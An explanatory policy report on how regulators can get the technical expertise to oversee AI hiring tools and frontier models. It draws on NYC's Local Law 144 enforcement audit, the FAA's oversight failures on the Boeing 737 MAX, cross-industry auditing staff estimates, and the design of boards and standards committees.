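In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had looked at 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17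 were real and included the one DCWP had found, the city had detected about 6% of them. The rate could be higher, because nobody has confirmed the other violations.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had published the results. They work for a consultancy that sells such audits, so they may benefit from stricter enforcement. A careful clerk could check whether an employer had posted a summary where applicants could find it, but judging the data and methods takes someone who understands statistics.

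New York City already had technical staff who could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations or used its own formal workbook for enforcement. Hiring more experts would not have fixed this unless DCWP were also required to consult them.

DCWP also waited for complaints, which rarely reached it. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls were misdirected, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller concluded that the city had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the city no such power.

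DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process to look for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

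Sam Levine became the agency's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. Levine previously dealt with AI-driven discrimination at the Federal Trade Commission, so hiring tools may get more attention later.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

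New York's agency had access to technical advice and did not use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do checks on the 737 MAX that the FAA could not judge. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

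The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA initially delegated about a third of the plans for showing that the 737 MAX met its rules, and by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten.

Boeing changed MCAS during development so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far in one activation as the original safety assessment had assumed. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

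More FAA engineers might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing withheld information. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Even so, an engineer who knew how MCAS worked would have had good reason to ask what happened if the sensor failed, and might have noticed that Boeing's answer was incomplete.

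Expertise also helps little if managers can ignore it. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that as many as 15 more could crash over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

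In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees may act on the agency's behalf. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain checks on critical systems. An AI regulator that lets private verifiers propose their own tests could ask its staff to explain each test without the verifier's help. If nobody can, the regulator is relying on the verifier much as the FAA relied on Boeing to understand MCAS.

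### How nine industries divide the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The systems covered aviation, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity. For each, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

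Public bodies did more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive, claims were expensive to check, or a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only those firms.

Frontier AI resembles aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in testing for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially when testers need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could review company governance, conduct most security audits and run simple benchmarks, with public oversight.

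The study describes how regulators divide the work but does not measure which arrangement catches the most faults. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why this matters. The FAA was formally responsible for certifying the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the checking.

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a US regulator of advanced AI would need by counting public staff in other industries and scaling the numbers to AI's 2024 revenue of about $25 billion.

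| US industry | Public staff on auditing | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Share of technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |

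They conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of people if the risks stay high and a few companies still dominate, but they call the figures rough. Aviation has about 29 public auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue, which would mean roughly 720 for a $25 billion AI industry. Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of work, however. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the same method would give about 2,900 staff, even if the same six companies were building the same number of models. The nuclear estimate is weaker still, because it multiplies a team of about 40 people by more than 30.

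The case for hundreds of staff is more convincing when it is based on how many people the tests need. In early 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated that expert attacks on a single frontier model might soon take 10 to 100 people working for a month, if the risks were high. They gave the same range for each of three other kinds of test, including attempts to draw out hidden abilities. Testing six such models a year, with 50 people working for a month on each of the four kinds of test, would require 100 people working all year.

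### Staff and pay at public AI bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-staffed public body that tests frontier models. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides testing.

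The US body has had much less money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute's 2025 funding was roughly eight times as much. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. All three bodies have since taken on more work, such as the AI Office's role in enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

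Pay makes it difficult for public bodies to hire technical staff. Ordinary US civil service salaries are capped just below $200,000, though some agencies can pay specialists more. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Frontier developers can offer an experienced researcher several times as much, plus shares. Public bodies can offer other attractions, such as access to several companies' models and work in the public interest, but they should still expect to lose people.

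The EU's AI Act sets unusually specific competence requirements for the national authorities that enforce most of it. Each must have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff.

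The words "permanently available" come close to the nuclear principle, because an authority that relied only on a list of consultants would not meet them. But the Act does not specify how many people are enough, or require anyone to test what they know. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities.

### A staffing plan for a small regulator

Suppose a small state regulator oversees five private auditors, who together send it 40 reports a year on products such as hiring programs and billing agents. The table shows one possible year of the regulator's technical work. The days for each task are assumed, and a real regulator should replace them with figures from its own records after the first year.

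| Task | Days by its own technical staff | Days bought from contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the criteria once a year | 100 | 0 |
| Reading 40 reports, five days each | 200 | 0 |
| Repeating four audits | 40 | 80 |
| Testing the five auditors on planted faults | 30 | 100 |
| Investigating three incidents, 40 days each | 120 | 0 |
| Advising on ten enforcement decisions | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 540 | 180 |

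If each employee has 180 days a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, the regulator needs three technical people. But with only three, one resignation could leave the team with nobody who understands security or statistics. Hiring five would be safer, with at least two people able to do each essential job.

Five technical employees at $250,000 each, three lawyers or investigators at $150,000 each and 180 contractor days at $2,000 would cost about $2.1 million a year, or a little over $50,000 per report. The regulator could recover this cost through fees. If there were ten incidents instead of three, it would need another 280 days of work, which would take most of the two extra people's time.

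Four repeat audits a year are enough to be useful. If a fifth of audits are deficient, four chosen at random have a 59% chance of including at least one deficient audit, and eight over two years have an 83% chance. Auditors would also know that any report might be checked.

This team could not test a frontier model. By Stein and colleagues' estimate, expert attacks alone would occupy all five technical employees for two to 20 months. A small regulator would have to outsource that work and keep someone on staff who can interpret the results.

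### Borrowed experts and shared units

One way to get scarce expertise is secondment, where an employer lends a member of staff for a year or two. An engineer from a frontier developer knows how the current models work and where companies tend to cut corners. But someone who expects to return to that developer has a reason not to embarrass it, and may bring back what they learn about its rivals.

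A regulator can limit these risks by keeping borrowed staff away from cases that involve their employer or its close competitors. It can also borrow from universities, other public agencies and auditors it does not oversee. Its permanent staff should be able to finish the work themselves, as ONR expects of nuclear companies. Sending its own staff out on secondment carries less risk, for example when an employee spends six months at a public testing institute.

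Several regulators could also share a testing unit. If 20 small regulators each paid $500,000 a year, they could employ 40 people at $250,000 each. The European Commission has such a unit, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps it enforce the Digital Services Act. The AI Act provides for shared testing facilities and a scientific panel of independent experts whom national authorities can call on.

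A small regulator that relies on a shared technical unit might wait months for help while the unit deals with a larger member's emergency. If 20 regulators share a unit whose test can't detect some kind of flaw, all of them will miss it, so some of them should occasionally send the same system to a different laboratory. Even so, a good shared unit would be much better than 20 regulators with one overworked specialist each.

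All of these arrangements leave some risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Industry can also influence the rules before a regulator hires anyone. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying shaped Local Law 144's definition of the tools it covers and its omission of disability, pregnancy and age.

Hiring experts can make regulatory capture worse, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them or hope to. But a regulator without experts has to accept those companies' account of their own products, so refusing to hire anyone with industry experience is a poor solution. Restricting staff from moving straight to a regulated company helps, though it also makes the job less attractive. A safeguard with fewer drawbacks is to record the technical staff's advice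 in writing and require managers to give reasons when they overrule it. FAA managers might have found it harder to side with Boeing if they had expected to publish their reasons.

### Boards and standards committees

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls the board of a nuclear company the "ultimate" intelligent customer and considers it good practice to train directors for the role. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX's safety. The shareholders claimed that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and had no way to ensure that safety problems reached the board. The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and insurers paid the $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product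 safety.

AI companies' boards differ in their technical knowledge. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has led OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024, and OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a release. Its other original members had backgrounds in technology companies, military intelligence and corporate law. One expert can ask the right questions for the whole committee, but if that person is absent or mistaken, the others may not notice a problem.

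Directors also depend on whoever briefs them. If the head of research presents the safety results, the committee sees the tests he or she considers important. An internal audit team that reports directly to the board, as Schuett proposes, gives directors a second source. Directors can also meet the outside evaluators without managers present.

A committee that only receives reports, like the committees in the White House accord, may be unable to settle a disagreement between its sources. US law addresses a similar problem in accounting by requiring that a listed company's audit committee have the authority to hire its own advisers at the company's expense. An AI safety committee could have the same right, with a budget for tests. If managers report that a model can't help with a cyberattack and the outside evaluator is unsure, the committee could order its own test before approving the release.

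Standards committees usually have plenty of technical experts, but many of them work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. National standards bodies nominate the experts on the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, and the experts' employers generally pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on EU policy, counted 143 members in early 2025, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

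Companies know best which tests are practical, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. But their employees have an interest in requirements that the companies' products already meet. A university researcher or a patients' group may be unable to afford years of meetings, so paying independent members with public money would make the committee more balanced.

Standards committees generally write by consensus and have no laboratories or test budgets of their own. A requirement to test for bias "using appropriate methods" may satisfy every member and still allow two auditors to reach opposite conclusions. Before adopting such a requirement, a committee could ask a public laboratory and a private one to apply the draft to the same hiring program. If one passes the program and the other fails it, the committee can fix the wording before thousands of companies have to use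 it.
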